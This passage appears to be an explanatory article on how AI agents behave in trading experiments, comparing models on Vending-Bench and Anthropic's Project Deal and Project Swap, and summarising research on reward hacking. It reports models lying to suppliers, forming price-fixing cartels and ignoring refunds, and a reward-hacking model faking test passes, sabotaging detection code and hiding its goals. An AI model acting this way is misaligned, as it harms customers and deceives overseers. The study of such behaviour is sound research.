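Despite these tactics, Opus 5 did not finish first. GPT-5.6 Sol ended the July games with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. (Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 comes from the solo test, although TechRepublic and Vending Times attribute it to the competition.) Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over the six games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails. The gap between the top two balances is too small over six games to prove that fair dealing raises profits, but the result suggests that refusing refunds and breaking truces gave Opus 5 no large advantage.

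### From one release to the next

The table lists the solo balances and conduct that Andon Labs reported for eight models. The Arena games had different line-ups, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

| Model | Average solo balance | Lied to suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Formed a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None seen | Never accepted an offer |
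| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None; considered and rejected it about 30 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |

All eight models date from a period when outcome-based training was standard at the large laboratories, yet they differed in whether they lied and whether they fixed prices. The two behaviors don't always occur together, since Opus 5.5 did one and refused the other.

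Conduct didn't change steadily in one direction from model to model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than its predecessors and had dropped their deceptive tactics, but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, found that Fable 5 used deceptive tactics again, falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Honesty probably doesn't explain Opus 4.8's lower earnings, because Fable 5 also earned less than the older Opus 4.7 and finished behind Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

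The company also compared the two models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, though the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

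These posts include one comparison that varies reasoning effort while keeping the model the same. Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", while Fable 5 earned about the same at every setting. More reasoning therefore did not reliably bring more profit in these tests. The company reports only balances for each setting, so it's unclear whether more reasoning made the models more or less honest.

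### A game with profit as the goal

The models' instructions make profit the primary goal and state that only the final balance counts, so some of the hard dealing is obedience. But the instructions did not tell the models to lie, and several models acknowledged a legal or moral limit before crossing it. Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed similar arrangements. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as market stabilisation.

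That remark also shows that the model knew it was in a simulation. Elsewhere it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson accepts that the models knew, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers consider the results closer to anecdotes than to a firm ranking of models. Petersson still thinks the results matter. People can usually tell a game from real life, and nobody has shown that current models reliably can.

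Awareness of the simulation doesn't fully explain Fable 5's behavior. The model refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to make it do so, although defrauding an imaginary insurer is as harmless as lying to an imaginary wholesaler. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful, but warns against reading too much into one test.

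Developers' own honesty tests may not predict this kind of conduct well. TechFeed reports that, days before news of the July games spread, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true if Anthropic's tests contain few situations in which lying to a third party earns the user money.

The published games did not test an instruction to deal honestly, though one would be easy to add. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark for AI managers, in which a clear instruction not to coerce other agents reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. If an honesty instruction stopped models from inventing quotes as easily, the invented quotes would reflect a missing instruction more than a fixed disposition.

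### A market for real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style their agent should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

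Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know this. Random assignment makes this comparison between models stronger than most in the field.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Using 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, the team estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each effect is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates use only completed sales, so even with random assignment, they may partly reflect Opus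 being better at finding keen buyers.

In the $65 sale, the agents showed habits familiar from older chat models. The buyer's agent, also running on Opus, announced at the start that it had up to $100 for a bicycle. The seller asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference exactly. They did this even though Opus is the stronger model and the more skilled seller, as Haiku's lower price for the same bicycle shows.

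People with the weaker agent seemed not to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Because the ends of the scale represent opposite parties, deals that favoured sellers and deals that favoured buyers could cancel out in these averages. A second measure, people's preference between their own results, avoids this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. That split could easily occur if opinion were evenly divided, but also if there were a moderate preference for Opus.

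Instructions about style made little measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that gain disappeared once the team accounted for their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid about 56 cents more, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The participants chose their own styles, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about models. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed. The agents were able to follow style instructions, and one played a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout at an employee's request.

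The tone of this market was very different from that of Vending-Bench. The participants were colleagues, some had asked their agents to be nice, and the agents had no instruction to maximise profit above everything else. Opus 4.5 is also older than the models that fixed prices in July, so the difference may come from the setting, the model or both.

### What the agent knows about its own side

Anthropic's next market, *Project Swap* (2026), had a more controlled design. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, so the team could check how well the agent had learned that person's preferences.

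An agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books. With ten books, that is about 27 of 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. The team considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it still allows many bad trades. Suppose two agents swap books because each predicts that its person would prefer the other's book, and each prediction independently has a 61% chance of being right. Both people gain in only 37% of swaps. In 48%, one gains and the other loses, and in 15% both lose. Real results should be better if the agents' mistakes are mostly about weak preferences.

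Bargaining skill can't fix such errors, since an agent that gets the wrong book has served its person badly however well it negotiated. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their participants, rather than how they traded. Experiments on price haggling don't test for this problem because the experimenter gives each agent an exact limit.

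The team then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This finding is firmer than the one from Project Deal because the experimenters changed the instructions themselves. It doesn't contradict the results of Vaccaro and colleagues' large competition, because every agent there ran on the same small chat model and only the instructions could vary.

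### Several changes at once

None of these markets can show how outcome-based training affects bargaining. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 differ in size, and probably in training data, preference tuning and reward training. Anthropic has not fully published how Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differ, so nobody outside the company can trace their different records on cartels to any one change.

Andon Labs attributes models' misbehavior to training environments that rewarded it. The company sees only the finished models, so it is inferring this from how they behave. Unless the developers also trained their models on business simulations, this is a claim about spillover, the change in bargaining that comes from rewards for other tasks.

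### Cheating on code and wider misconduct

The best evidence that rewards on one task can change a model's behavior on others comes from coding. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to fake the result, for example by making the program exit with a success code before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat this way.

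The team gave a pretrained model information about several such tricks, in one version by training it further on documents that described them. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that the team knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores on a range of tests for misconduct got worse, although nothing in the reward had encouraged misconduct outside the coding tasks. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be better behaved than it was.

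Preference tuning on ordinary chat prompts reduced the model's misconduct but did not eliminate it. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Similarly, a model might bargain courteously and fairly in a short conversation but invent quotes during a long purchasing task.

Stopping the cheating prevented the wider misconduct, and so did more varied safety training. The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the team added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model learns something about what kind of agent it is when it cheats against its instructions, but learns only how to cheat when it has permission. The reward and the behavior it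 reinforced were almost the same in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine whether the wider misconduct developed.

This experiment has the before-and-after design that the market studies lack. However, the team supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that such spillover can happen but not how much of it exists in commercial models. It also did not include a negotiation. Lying to a supplier is closer to sabotage than to hard bargaining, so the findings are much more relevant to honesty in bargaining than to prices or concessions.

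Nobody appears to have published a measurement of one model's bargaining before and after outcome-based training on coding or mathematics. *Coopshift* compared training stages, but it measured cooperation, and most of its final stages used preference tuning. Hua and colleagues measured transfer only between kinds of negotiation. They found that training on scheduling negotiations made a model worse at haggling, so even the direction of any effect from coding is hard to guess. A developer that has saved versions of a model from before and after its coding training could run the missing experiment without much difficulty.
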